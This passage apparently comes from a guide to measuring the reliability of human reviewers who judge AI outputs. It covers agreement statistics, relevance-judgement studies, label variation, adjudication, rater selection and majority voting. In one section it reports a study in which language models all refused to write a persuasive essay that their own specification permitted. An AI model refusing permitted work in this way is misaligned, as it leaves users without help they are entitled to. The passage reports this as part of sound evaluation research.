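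About half of the errors (53) affected a grade. When Rogers and colleagues corrected these, the overall scores of 20 students fell and those of three rose, so the mistakes had mostly favored students. This may not reflect leniency, because an examiner can credit a student with an action that never happened without meaning to be generous. In a test with two possible verdicts, a lenient reviewer flags fewer outputs, both correct and faulty, which lowers the detection rate as well as the false-alarm rate.

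### Changes from one verdict to the next

Search-engine testing offers a way to check whether reviewers are consistent with themselves. Since the early 1990s, researchers have compared search engines at the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which NIST, the US standards agency, organizes. Each engine searches the same documents for the same topics. Human assessors then read the results and judge each one's relevance to the topic. Usually one assessor judges all the results for a topic, often hundreds of documents.

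In *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements*, Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson (2011) searched eight years of TREC judgements for pairs of near-identical documents, such as copies of a web page on two sites or a news story that an agency sent out twice. They counted only pairs in which the assessor had called at least one copy relevant. With two possible verdicts, assessors contradicted themselves on 15% to 19% of these pairs, depending on the collection. With three grades of relevance, the figure reached 24%. Two of the 58 pairs that the researchers inspected in one collection were not true duplicates, which is far too few to explain the result.

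In all five collections, the two copies of a document were further apart in the judging order when the verdicts differed than when they matched, although the difference was statistically significant in only three. In the TREC-6 collection, an average of 133 documents separated the copies in inconsistent pairs, compared with 32 in consistent pairs. Assessors might have tired, forgotten their first verdict or gradually changed their idea of what counted as relevant. Forgetting or drift probably explains at least part of the pattern, because assessors were more consistent when they had seen similar documents in between, which tiredness alone wouldn't explain.

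The order of the documents also affected the labels, because an assessor's previous verdict influenced the next one. In the largest collection, assessors changed from "irrelevant" on the first copy to "relevant" on the second in 3% of cases, but in 8% when they had just called another document relevant. An alternative set of judgements for TREC-6 came from assessors who ran their own searches and so tended to see similar documents close together. They contradicted themselves on 8% of pairs, compared with 16% under the standard procedure. The two sets covered different documents, so the order may not account for the whole difference.

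If a reviewer's own last verdict can sway the next one, a colleague's verdict probably can too. A reviewer who has seen a colleague's verdict and then agrees with it adds little evidence, so careful studies hide earlier verdicts. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) asked eight academics to re-judge documents from a TREC test. They told the academics that others had judged the documents before but withheld the grades. They also had the academics use a special search engine for background reading, so that they would not come across the old grades online.

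Viewing conditions can also change people's verdicts on an output. In *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?* (Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues, 2024), 50 people watched simulated self-driving cars and rated each drive from 1 (very unsafe) to 5 (very safe). An automatic oracle commonly used in this field passes a drive if the car stays in its lane, and participants rated the drives it passed as safer than those it failed. But they also felt significantly safer when they could control the car's speed with a keyboard, although the car still did the steering and sometimes crashed.

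This is only weak evidence of bias, because a person who controls the speed also changes the drive being rated, and the drives with speed control came after the others. The study also doesn't measure how accurate the participants were. That would require a ground truth, and lane-keeping can't provide one, since a car that runs a red light while staying in its lane would pass a lane-keeping check. The result is still a warning to anyone who collects ratings of "safety" or "quality" that two groups of reviewers can give different ratings because only one group could control the speed.

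### Measuring agreement

Most teams have no logs or duplicate documents to check reviewers against, so they usually give the same outputs to two reviewers and measure how often they agree. The simplest measure, percentage agreement, is the share of outputs that get the same verdict from both. Some of that agreement is due to chance. Two reviewers who each flag a random 10% of outputs without reading them will agree on 82%, since both pass 81% and both flag 1%.

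Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 if the reviewers always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would produce.

In the example of the shop's support assistant, two reviewers read all 1,000 replies, 200 of which are faulty. Each has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and neither one's mistakes make the other's more likely. Their flags coincide on 128 of the faulty replies (64%) and 8 of the good ones (1%), or 136 in all. They both pass another 656, so they agree on 792 replies and $p_o = 0.792$.

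Each reviewer flags 240 replies, or 24%. If they had chosen those replies at random, both would have flagged $0.24 \times 0.24 = 5.8\%$ and both would have passed $0.76 \times 0.76 = 57.8\%$, so $p_e = 0.635$. This gives

$$\kappa = \frac{0.792 - 0.635}{1 - 0.635} = 0.43$$

Once the shop has improved the assistant and only 20 replies in 1,000 are faulty, the same two reviewers each flag 114. They agree on 818, slightly more than before, but chance alone would now produce agreement on 79.8%:

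$$\kappa = \frac{0.818 - 0.798}{1 - 0.798} = 0.10$$

| | 200 faulty replies | 20 faulty replies |
|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers flag | 136 | 23 |
| Only the first flags | 104 | 91 |
| Only the second flags | 104 | 91 |
| Both pass | 656 | 795 |
| Agreement | 79% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.43 | 0.10 |

Kappa depends on how common faults are as well as on the reviewers, so a lower kappa doesn't show that the reviewers had become careless, and comparing kappas from different batches is risky. The low value still reflects a real drop in how often the second reviewer confirms the first one's flags, from 57% in the first batch to 20% in the second. The rate drops because most flags are false alarms when faults are rare.

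Krippendorff's alpha measures disagreement instead. If $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected if someone shuffled all the verdicts at random, then

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For two reviewers who flag equally often in a large batch, alpha is almost the same as kappa (0.43 in the first example and 0.10 in the second), but alpha also works with more than two reviewers and with missing verdicts. On a graded scale, it can treat "good" against "excellent" as a smaller disagreement than "poor" against "excellent".

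Alpha has the same difficulty with rare labels. *Exposía* (Zyska, Rozovskaya and colleagues, 2026) describes a university course in which students wrote research proposals and reviewed one another's drafts. Two instructors independently graded each draft on 36 criteria and each student review on 24. For the criteria that let instructors give a review additional points, agreement was 0.98 but alpha was −0.01.

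Alpha can be near zero even when reviewers agree on almost every item. Suppose two instructors grade 100 reviews, and each gives an additional point to one review, but not the same one. They agree that 98 reviews deserve no point and never agree on one that does, so $D_o = 0.02$. Two of the 200 marks are points, so randomly shuffled marks would disagree 1.99% of the time, which puts alpha very slightly below zero.

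Zyska and colleagues regard percentage agreement as more informative when one label makes up over 90% of the cases. They have a point, because an alpha that rests on two marks is very weak evidence. But in the example, an instructor who never gave a point would agree with each of the others on 99 reviews. When the rare label matters most, as it does when testers look for faults, it is better to report how often one reviewer confirms the other's flags, along with the number of flags.

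Agreement was also modest on the more ordinary criteria. Across all the criteria for proposals, average agreement was 0.79 and average alpha was 0.20. These instructors had calibration sessions and written guidelines, and spent one to two hours on each proposal.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

None of these statistics uses the ground truth. Two reviewers who pass every reply agree perfectly but detect no faults. If only 20 of 1,000 replies are faulty, they are still right 98% of the time. Two reviewers who both think the shop accepts returns for 60 days, when the limit is 30, will confirm each other's mistakes.

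Disagreement reveals more, as it does between rival programs. In the batch with 200 faulty replies, the two reviewers disagree on 208 of the 1,000. If each reply has one right verdict, they must have made at least 208 errors, an average error rate of at least 10.4%. Their true error rate is 12%, because they also made errors on replies where both were wrong, which comparing their verdicts cannot detect. Similarly, if one assessor judges duplicates and contradicts herself on 19% of pairs, at least 9.5% of her verdicts on the paired documents are wrong, unless her standard was unsettled, in which case there may be no error to count.

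High agreement between reviewers does not guarantee that they are correct. Rogers and colleagues measured agreement between the clinical examiners with Gwet's AC2, a relative of kappa that is less sensitive to rare labels. It ranged from about 0.65 to 0.86, which is conventionally "substantial" to "near-perfect". Yet the same examiners had made factual errors in 61% of their assessments, and an exam board that looked only at agreement would have had no reason to check for them.

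The standard procedure calculates the exam's pass mark from the examiners' own grades, so generous mistakes about some students raised the pass mark for all of them. When the researchers corrected every error that had affected a grade, the pass mark fell from 46.3% to 45.2% and one student went from failing to passing. Examiners had also wrongly marked down two of that student's own actions. One student in 30 is too few to estimate how often this happens, but a candidate close to the pass mark can clearly fail because of examiners' mistakes about other people.

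### Voorhees's experiments with search engines

TREC faced the problem of unreliable assessors on a large scale. If people disagree about which documents are relevant, a comparison of search engines might depend on who did the judging. Ellen Voorhees tested this in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (2000).

Her first experiment used the topics from TREC-4. NIST collected three independent sets of judgements for each topic, one from its primary assessor and two from secondary assessors. In total, 14 people took part. For each topic, the secondary assessors judged a sample of up to 200 documents that the primary assessor had called relevant and 200 that they had called irrelevant.

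The assessors disagreed a great deal. Overlap, a common measure of agreement in this field, is the number of documents that both assessors call relevant divided by the number that at least one does. Parry and colleagues report that Voorhees found overlaps of around 0.4, so two assessors agreed on only about four of every ten documents that at least one of them thought relevant.

Voorhees then built many alternative answer keys. For each topic she could use the judgements of any of the three assessors, so the 48 topics that NIST lists allow $3^{48}$ different keys. She took a sample of these keys, scored all the search engines with each one, and compared the resulting rankings.

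She compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs of engines that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. The average tau was 0.938, according to NIST, so switching answer keys reversed the order of only about three pairs of engines in every hundred. The results were similar with other topics, scoring methods and kinds of assessor, and when a group's opinion replaced an individual's.

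TREC's procedure helps to explain this. The same assessor judges the documents from every engine on a given topic, so a strict assessor is strict with all of them. Assessors don't know which engines found a document or how highly they ranked it, so they can't favour an engine on purpose. Each engine's score is an average over dozens of topics with different assessors, which reduces the effect of any one person's peculiarities.

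Parry and colleagues repeated the experiment under harder conditions. They used 43 queries from a 2019 TREC test. Assessors in that test saw only the query, without a description of what the searcher wanted, and chose one of four grades instead of answering yes or no. Agreement was even lower than in Voorhees's study, but the rankings were about as stable, with an average tau of 0.90, or five reversed pairs in a hundred.

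### When reviewers' errors cancel

A little algebra shows what a comparison needs. Suppose a reviewer with detection rate $d$ and false-alarm rate $f$ judges a system whose true share of faulty outputs is $p$. The reviewer flags a share $f + (d - f)\,p$ of its outputs. For two systems, A and B, the difference between the flag rates is

$$(d - f)(p_A - p_B)$$

A reviewer who flags faulty outputs more often than good ones will flag the worse system more often, provided that $d$ and $f$ are the same for both systems and there are enough outputs for luck to average out. The false alarms cancel in the comparison, and the reviewer's errors shrink the gap between the systems without reversing it. The table applies the formula to two versions of the support assistant, judged by a reviewer with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, except in the last row, where the detection rate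 for version B is 60%.

| | True fault rate of A | True fault rate of B | Flag rate of A | Flag rate of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear difference | 20% | 10% | 24% | 17% |
| Close contest | 20% | 19% | 24% | 23.3% |
| Reviewer misses more of B's faults | 20% | 25% | 24% | 22.5% |

In the first row the reviewer ranks the versions correctly, but the absolute scores are wrong. If the shop had promised to release version B only when fewer than 15% of its replies were faulty, the reviewer's 17% would block a version that meets the requirement. The same problem arises with a pass mark. In the experiment by Parry and colleagues, most engines also scored lower with the new judgements than with the original ones, though their order changed little. A published score therefore means little without the judgements used to calculate it.

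When two versions are close in quality, the shop may not have enough data to tell which is better. A true gap of one percentage point shrinks to 0.7 points in the flag rates. If the reviewer reads 1,000 replies from each version, chance alone typically moves the difference by about 1.9 points in either direction. For the gap to be twice the typical chance variation, the shop would need about 29,500 replies from each version, compared with 12,600 with a perfect reviewer.

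Past a certain point, more data stops helping because the answer key is only one person's opinion. Parry and colleagues ranked documents by their academics' grades and scored the result against the original judgements, as if the academics were a search engine. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the academics' combined grades scored 0.81, and the best search engines at the time scored 0.78 to 0.80. An engine that scored well above 0.81 would be predicting the original assessors' opinions better than other careful readers could, and searchers might not notice the improvement. Parry and colleagues therefore think that a test collection can expire.

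Bias towards one system is the most serious case because it can reverse the ranking. In the last row of the table, version B is worse than version A. Suppose version B writes so fluently that the reviewer overlooks more of its mistakes. It then gets fewer flags and appears better. Reading more replies would only make the shop more confident in the wrong choice.

Something like this may have happened with the 2019 TREC judgements. When Parry and colleagues switched to the new judgements, some engines that used large language models, or had learned from them, fell in the ranking. One possible reason is that developers had spent years tuning their engines on the same test and had fitted them to the original assessors' tastes. But the researchers also suggest that some engines fell because these models are sensitive to the order in which they receive the documents, so the evidence for bias is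 only suggestive.

The order of judging could also favour some systems. Scholer and colleagues divided the relevant documents in each TREC collection into those judged early and those judged late, then ranked the systems separately on each half. The two rankings agreed poorly, with tau between 0.40 and 0.70. In most of the collections, random halves agreed significantly better. Drift in the assessors' standards might explain this, but the assessors had judged the documents in order of their identification codes, which in the older collections grouped them by news source. The early and late halves therefore contained different kinds of documents, and some systems may have been better at finding one kind. If each assessor had received the documents in random order, drift would have affected all the sources about equally, and the comparison could have separated the two explanations.

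## When reviewers disagree because the standard is unclear

Suppose ten reviewers read a reply in which the support assistant offers a customer a voucher for a late parcel. Six pass it and four flag it. Since the managers have never decided who should get a voucher, the shop can't simply count the four flags as errors.

### Why panels split

The four may have been careless. Someone who skims a reply or clicks the wrong button will usually correct the verdict on a second look, and a team that makes many such mistakes needs better screening or shorter shifts.

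The case may also be hard to judge. Whether the parcel was late could depend on a confusing entry in the carrier's log. A right verdict exists, and a reviewer with more time or better knowledge of the logs would find it.

Even careful experts disagree when an instruction is unclear. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguity, where the context needed to interpret a task is missing, from vagueness, where a concept is poorly defined. Reviewers can resolve ambiguity if they are given the missing context, such as a delivery date they couldn't see. If they are told to flag "inappropriate compensation", which is vague, they need someone to define "inappropriate".

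Finally, reviewers can agree on the facts and the wording and still differ in values. One thinks a shop owes its customers something for any inconvenience, and another thinks vouchers reward people for complaining. Checking the carrier's log won't resolve this disagreement, so somebody has to decide whose judgement counts.

### Asking a hundred people

The obvious response to a split is to ask more people. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) did this on a large scale in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*. In natural language inference, a standard task in language research, a reader sees a short text and a statement and decides whether the statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. The researchers took 3,113 examples from two well-known collections, SNLI and MNLI, choosing ones where only three of the five original readers had picked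 the majority label. They added 1,532 examples of a related task, in which readers choose the likelier of two explanations, and collected 100 new labels for every example. The resulting dataset, ChaosNLI, has 464,500 labels.

The larger panel sometimes settled the disagreement. Five readers had split three to two in favour of "correct" on whether a woman wearing headphones is listening to music. Of the 100 new readers, 93 chose "neither". But new readers split evenly, 50 for "correct" and 50 for "neither", on whether a person "gliding with a huge parachute" is "falling to safety".

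The new majority label differed from the old one on 25% of the SNLI examples and 32% of the MNLI examples. These rates are high because the researchers had picked contested examples. The changed labels make up about 4% and 5% of the full sets from which the examples came.

Carelessness can't explain most of these splits. Readers had to pass a test and a training round, and about one in ten of their later examples was a hidden check that earlier readers had labeled almost unanimously. Average accuracy on these checks settled at around 92%, which is too high for slips alone to produce an even split. The researchers also recruited a separate panel of 100 people to label 200 examples from each collection. The two panels' splits differed by only 0.04 to 0.07 on average, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). Yet their majority labels differed on 6% of the SNLI examples and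 14% of the MNLI examples, because a few votes can change the majority when the split is close.

Suppose 56% of all readers would call a statement incorrect and 44% would choose "neither". A panel of five will have a majority for "neither" 39% of the time, and a panel of 100 about 10% of the time. Adding reviewers gives the tester a more precise estimate of how readers are split, but it doesn't resolve their disagreement.

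### How to find the cause

To find out why a panel split, a tester can ask the same people again, collect written reasons, revise the instruction and compare groups of reviewers. The table shows what to expect in clear cases.

| Cause | Same reviewer, weeks later | Written reasons | With a clearer instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Verdict often changes | Don't fit the output | Split remains |
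| Hard case | Several reviewers waver | Cite different facts or admit guessing | Split remains |
| Unclear instruction | Verdict usually stays the same | Same facts, different readings of the rule | Split shrinks |
| Different values | Verdict usually stays the same | Same facts and reading, different priorities | Split may shrink, but objections remain |

The tester should hide the earlier verdicts when repeating the ratings. If one reviewer changes their verdict on many outputs, the problem is probably the reviewer. It is more likely to be the output when many reviewers change their verdicts on the same one. A stable verdict can still be wrong, since a reviewer who has misunderstood the returns policy will make the same mistake next month.

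Written reasons can show that two reviewers disagree less than their verdicts suggest. In the university course that Zyska and colleagues describe, two instructors graded the same draft on whether it stated a clear research question. One gave it 1 point out of 2 and the other gave it 0, but both had noticed that the question was missing. They needed a definition of what earns one point, which rereading the draft would not have given them. *Agree, Disagree, Explain (2025)* offers broader support for collecting reasons, since annotators in two sets of inference examples were highly likely to give the same label when they gave the same kind of reason.

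In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators label 500 examples from ChaosNLI and write a sentence to justify each label. Annotators could choose more than one label per example. At least a month later, they judged whether each of the 1,933 justifications made sense, with their own and their colleagues' shown together without names. They upheld 88.6% of their own. The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the annotators who had given it still stood by their reason. Removing these errors cut the average number of different labels per example from 1.76 to 1.5, so errors accounted for part of the variation, but much of it remained.

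The method doesn't isolate slips perfectly, because a colleague's good argument can also change someone's mind. In one example, the text read that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the statement was that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator had called this a contradiction because the text gives 5 or 6 cents, not $5. The annotator later rejected that reason, but two of the other three annotators accepted it.

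A larger panel that judges its own work in this way can also look for patterns among pairs of reviewers. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, model the probability $P$ that one reviewer (the judge) upholds another's label:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha + u_{\text{labeller}} + u_{\text{judge}} + u_{\text{item}} + u_{\text{pair}}$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the average, and each $u$ adjusts it for a particular labeller, judge, item or pair of reviewers. If the item adjustments vary far more than the rest, the reviewers probably share a standard and find some items hard. If the pair adjustments vary a lot, some reviewers consistently accept each other's reasoning and reject other people's, which suggests that reviewers are interpreting the task in different ways.

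Whether error rates vary more between examples or between annotators can depend on the definition of an error. When Chew and colleagues analysed the VariErr labels and counted departures from the consensus as errors, error rates varied more between examples. When they instead counted an annotator's rejection of their own label as an error, almost all the variation was between annotators. With only four annotators, one unusually self-critical person could produce much of that difference.

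To test an instruction, the tester should give the old wording to one group of fresh reviewers and the new wording to a similar group, because people who have already judged the outputs may remember their verdicts. Higher agreement under the new wording isn't always an improvement. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement? (2025)*, a study of video labelling, warns that higher agreement can reflect either less arbitrary variation or a loss of meaningful variation. If the shop bans vouchers for parcels less than five days late, reviewers who think the ban unfair will still flag the same replies as everyone else. The tester can detect their disagreement by asking separately whether the reply follows the rule and whether the rule is good.

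Comparing groups can reveal only part of a difference in values. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) used online comments that thousands of people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. A standard model, which makes a single prediction per comment, was off from individual ratings by 0.90 points on average. Its error was 0.83 for Asian annotators and 1.12 for Black annotators, so it represented some groups much worse than others. The average error fell to 0.81 for a model that was also given each annotator's group memberships, and to 0.61 for one that could learn from each person's own ratings as well. Most of the improvement therefore came from accounting for differences between individuals, which a comparison of group averages would miss.

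### Keeping the split or forcing a verdict

Plank (2022) argues in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* that researchers should stop treating every split as noise. She defines human label variation as plausible variation in people's labels, as distinct from errors such as slips of attention. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" suggests that the different views can't all hold. She recommends that researchers publish every reviewer's label and score systems against the whole distribution of labels. She accepts that a single answer makes sense when people largely agree, as they do on whether a picture contains a bird.

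The argument for keeping the individual verdicts is strong, because a team can calculate a majority from them later but can't recover them from the majority. A six-to-four split on the voucher also gives the shop a reason to look at its policy, and recording only "pass" would hide that split.

But the shop must either send the reply or hold it back, so it needs a rule for turning the distribution into a decision. Following the majority is only one option. If a bad reply could injure someone, the shop might hold back any reply that two reviewers in ten flag. The right threshold depends on how bad each mistake would be and on why the reviewers disagree. If four reviewers in ten flag a reply because the logs are hard to read, their flags are evidence of a fault, but if they flag it because they dislike vouchers, the split doesn't mean that the reply has a 40% chance of being faulty.

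When people disagree about values, the majority label reflects the population the panel came from. Suppose 80% of the shop's staff would pass the reply but only 30% of its customers would. On a panel of seven staff members and three customers, the expected share of passes is 65%. With three staff members and seven customers it is 45%, so the typical majority verdict changes even though nobody has changed their mind. If the managers decide that a reply is acceptable when most customers would accept it, the majority opinion among customers becomes the ground truth, and a panel of customers estimates it. Without such a decision, neither majority is the ground truth.

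Gordon and colleagues built a system that lets the user choose explicitly whose judgments count. It learns to predict how each person in the dataset would rate a new comment. The user specifies a jury of 12, for example six women and six men, and the system repeatedly draws matching people from the dataset and combines their predicted ratings. When moderators of online communities specified juries, the share of non-White jurors was 2.9 times that in the original data. The juries' verdicts differed from a standard model's on 14% of comments.

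The 14% doesn't show that the new verdicts were better, and it may not come entirely from the change of jurors, because the jury system also predicted average ratings more accurately than the standard model when both were tested on the same mix of people. The jurors' votes are predictions of what real people would say, so the system can misrepresent the people it is meant to include. Its main advantage is that a critic can see who is on the jury and argue for a different one.

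### How forced choices affect the choice of an automated rater

Teams often pick the automated rater (a language model that judges outputs) that agrees best with human reviewers. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, show that teams can pick a bad rater this way when reviewers must give one verdict but consider several defensible.

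Imagine ten borderline replies that human reviewers think could reasonably count as either fine or faulty. When they have to choose, they say "fine".

| | Verdicts considered defensible | Forced choice | Agreement with humans' forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | Fine or faulty | Fine | |
| Rater A | Fine only | Fine | 100% |
| Rater B | Fine or faulty | Faulty | 0% |

If the shop wants to hold back every reply that could reasonably count as faulty, it needs rater B, even though rater A looks perfect and rater B looks useless. Rater B would catch all ten such replies, while rater A would let them all through.

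Forced choices don't contain enough information to correct this. The even split over the parachute could have come from two groups of 50 readers with firm opinions, or from 100 readers who found both answers reasonable and picked one at random. Nie and colleagues told unsure readers to choose the best category, so we can't tell from the labels which happened. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how raters choose, forced choices reveal the underlying views only if the instructions specify what to do when several answers seem right. They recommend adding a "Maybe" option that means several answers seem right. If this isn't possible, reviewers can mark every answer they consider reasonable.

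The researchers measured how language models behave under both formats. On a task about fluent writing, models that chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one 10% to 53% of the time, depending on the model. The researchers had no equivalent data for people, so they tried a range of assumptions about what the human reviewers would also have accepted. On a task that involved rating toxic comments, Mistral Small ranked first of eight models by the fuller measure but seventh on forced choices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on forced choices, but its decisions about which comments to filter were 30% less consistent with the human reviewers' decisions than Mistral Small's were.

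In the published version, which covers 11 tasks and nine models, Guerdan and colleagues report losses of up to 31% from choosing a rater by the standard method. On some tasks both methods selected the same rater. The models are old and the human views were partly assumed, so the results don't show which rater to choose, but they do show that a high agreement score can depend on how people and models break ties. Checking this takes fairly few ratings, because 100 items rated in both formats were enough to recover most of the benefit.

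### Using disagreement to repair a specification

When reviewers disagree over an unclear rule, the tester can see where the rule needs improvement. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight et al., 2025) uses this idea to find faults in model specifications, the documents in which AI companies describe how their models should behave.

They drew pairs of values from a list of 3,307 and had language models write requests that put the two values in conflict. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to cloud computing will save 50%. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered more than 300,000 such requests. Another model scored every answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value, and the researchers measured disagreement by the spread of the scores. The models disagreed substantially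 on more than 70,000 requests.

Models from different companies may diverge because they follow different rules, so the researchers also examined five OpenAI models, which share one published specification. Three models from different companies judged by majority vote whether each answer complied with the specification. The table counts an answer as flagged if the majority found it non-compliant or unclear.

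| | Random requests | Requests on which the OpenAI models diverged |
|---|---|---|
| All five answers pass | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| At least one flagged | 23.9% | 82.1% |
| All five flagged | 1.1% | 5.1% |

The last row is the most informative because if five quite different answers all break the rules, the rules may leave no acceptable answer. The share of requests with all five answers flagged rose from 0.7% in the group where the OpenAI models diverged least to 9.7% in the group where they diverged most.

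Reading individual cases revealed several kinds of fault in the specification. Some rules conflicted. Answering a borderline research question broke a safety rule, but refusing broke the rule to assume good intentions. The specification also lacked detail. When a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence, every model refused, but only some suggested safer alternatives. All the answers passed because the specification didn't rank the more helpful ones higher. Other wording was open to interpretation. One judge saw nothing false in a homeschooling plan that left out evolution, while another thought the omission violated the requirement of factual accuracy.

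The rates are less certain than the examples. Pairs of judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of answers. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of these disagreements to different readings of the specification. That supports their case, but it also means the count of violations depends on the judges. If one judge's flag is enough, the share of the most contested requests with all five answers flagged rises from 9.7% to 49.4%. Searching for disagreement also misses faults the models share. All five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the specification told them to present views from across the spectrum of opinion.

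The shop can apply the same method to its vouchers. A tester collects the replies that split the panel and finds the wording in the guidelines that each side relied on, or notes that the guidelines don't cover the case. The managers then write a rule, such as "offer a voucher if the parcel is more than five days late", with one example that qualifies and one that doesn't. Reviewers must judge the old replies again, because the new rule may change which ones are faulty. They should also try the rule on new replies, since a rule that settles ten known cases may fail on an order that arrives in two parcels a week apart.

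### Adjudication

Until the rule is clear, somebody still has to settle the individual cases. In conventional adjudication, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues describe it, reviewers discuss their reasons and agree on one label, and any label that changes counts as an error. A more careful procedure keeps the causes of disagreement separate:

1. Each reviewer records a verdict and a reason alone. The tester saves both so that later discussion can't overwrite them.
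2. The tester selects the split cases and adds a few unanimous ones, because reviewers who agree can all be wrong.
3. Reviewers read one another's reasons without names and judge again separately. Many slips disappear at this point.
4. If a split remains, the adjudicator looks for its cause. A missing fact goes to someone who can look it up, an unclear rule to the person responsible for it, and a dispute about values to someone with the authority to choose.
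5. The adjudicator records the final verdict, the grounds for it and any remaining split.

In the VariErr study, each annotator spent about 26 hours on the original labels and another 15 on the second round, judging the justifications. A team would save time by adjudicating only the split cases and a small sample of the rest.

Open discussion is quicker, but it can replace a real split with the opinion of the most senior person. Suppose the head of customer support dislikes vouchers and says so first. The six reviewers who passed the reply change their verdicts, and the record shows ten flags, just as it would for an obviously faulty reply. Anyone who later compares the reviewers' original verdicts with this record will conclude that six of them were wrong, and a team that uses it to choose an automated rater will favour one that flags vouchers.

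Weber-Genzel and colleagues kept their annotators anonymous to reduce such group pressure, and didn't require them to agree on one label. Anonymity works less well in a small team, where people recognize each other's opinions and writing. The head of support can help by speaking last, or by staying out of the discussion until the others have recorded their second verdicts. If the managers want the head's opinion to be the standard, they can write it into the guidelines so the panel doesn't have to debate it.

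## Combining verdicts by votes, weights and discussion

Few teams have the resources to adjudicate every disagreement between reviewers, so most use a fixed rule to turn the verdicts into a decision. They may hold back a reply if most reviewers flag it, or if any reviewer does, or they may give some reviewers more weight than others. Some teams also let reviewers discuss the reply before they vote, which can correct a mistake or spread it to the whole panel.

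### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet published the basic result about majorities in 1785. He considered a group choosing between two options, one of which is correct. Every member is right with the same probability $c$, and whether one member is right has no bearing on whether another is. For an odd number of members $N$, the smallest majority is $m = (N+1)/2$, and the majority is right with probability

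$$P_N = \sum_{h=m}^{N} \binom{N}{h}\, c^h (1-c)^{N-h}$$

The theorem, as stated in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984), is that this probability rises towards 1 as the group grows if $c$ is above one half, and falls towards 0 if it is below one half.

| Members | Each right 80% of the time | Each right 60% | Each right 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
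| 1 | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 90% | 65% | 35% |
| 5 | 94% | 68% | 32% |
| 11 | 99% | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 98% | 2% |

To see why, imagine two new members joining the group. They can change the result only if the old majority was a single vote and both of them vote against it. If the old majority was wrong, two right votes rescue the decision, and if it was right, two wrong votes spoil it. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives

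$$P_{N+2} - P_N = \binom{N}{m}\, c^m (1-c)^m (2c-1)$$

The last factor has the same sign as $c - \tfrac{1}{2}$, so the newcomers help when $c$ is above one half and do harm when it is below.

A reviewer who is right most of the time can still miss most of the faulty outputs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a version of the jury theorem that requires each juror to be right more than half the time both when the defendant is guilty and when the defendant is innocent. For testers, this means each reviewer needs a detection rate above 50% and a false-alarm rate below 50%.

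Suppose three lenient reviewers each detect 40% of the support assistant's faulty replies and wrongly flag 2% of the good ones. If 20% of replies are faulty, each reviewer judges about 86% of all replies correctly, because most replies are good. Yet a majority vote catches only 35% of the faulty replies, fewer than each reviewer catches alone. The flags are still informative, since each reviewer is 20 times as likely to flag a faulty reply as a good one. If the shop holds back every reply with at least one flag, it catches 78% of the faulty replies and wrongly holds 6% of the good ones.

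The theorem also implies that a huge panel of competent members is almost never wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this conclusion untenable, because real members share evidence and methods that can mislead them all at once.

### How many flags are enough

The shop's usual reviewers are better. Each has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and they err independently. All three flag a faulty reply with probability $0.8^3 = 51.2\%$, and exactly two flag it with probability $3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 38.4\%$, so a majority vote catches 89.6% of faulty replies. The same calculation for good replies gives a false-alarm rate of 2.8%. The last two columns show each rule's results for 1,000 replies, 200 of them faulty.

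| Hold the reply if | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Faults missed | Good replies held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, working alone, flags it | 80% | 10% | 40 | 80 |
| Any of three flags it | 99.2% | 27.1% | 2 | 217 |
| At least two of three flag it | 89.6% | 2.8% | 21 | 22 |
| All three flag it | 51.2% | 0.1% | 98 | 1 |

A majority vote makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single reviewer. The other two rules reduce one kind of error but increase the other, so the choice among the three depends on how serious each kind of error is.

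About 214 replies get exactly one flag, and 194 of them are good. If the shop holds these back, it stops 19 faults but raises 194 false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a missed fault does more than ten times as much harm as a false alarm. Another 98 replies get exactly two flags, and 77 of those are faulty. Sending them out is worthwhile only if a false alarm does more than 3.6 times as much harm as a missed fault. The shop could reasonably hold back clumsy apologies on a majority vote and replies that promise refunds on a single flag.

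Three reviewers also take more work than one, but under majority rule the third needs to read only the 208 of the 1,000 replies on which the first two disagree.

### Weighting the witnesses

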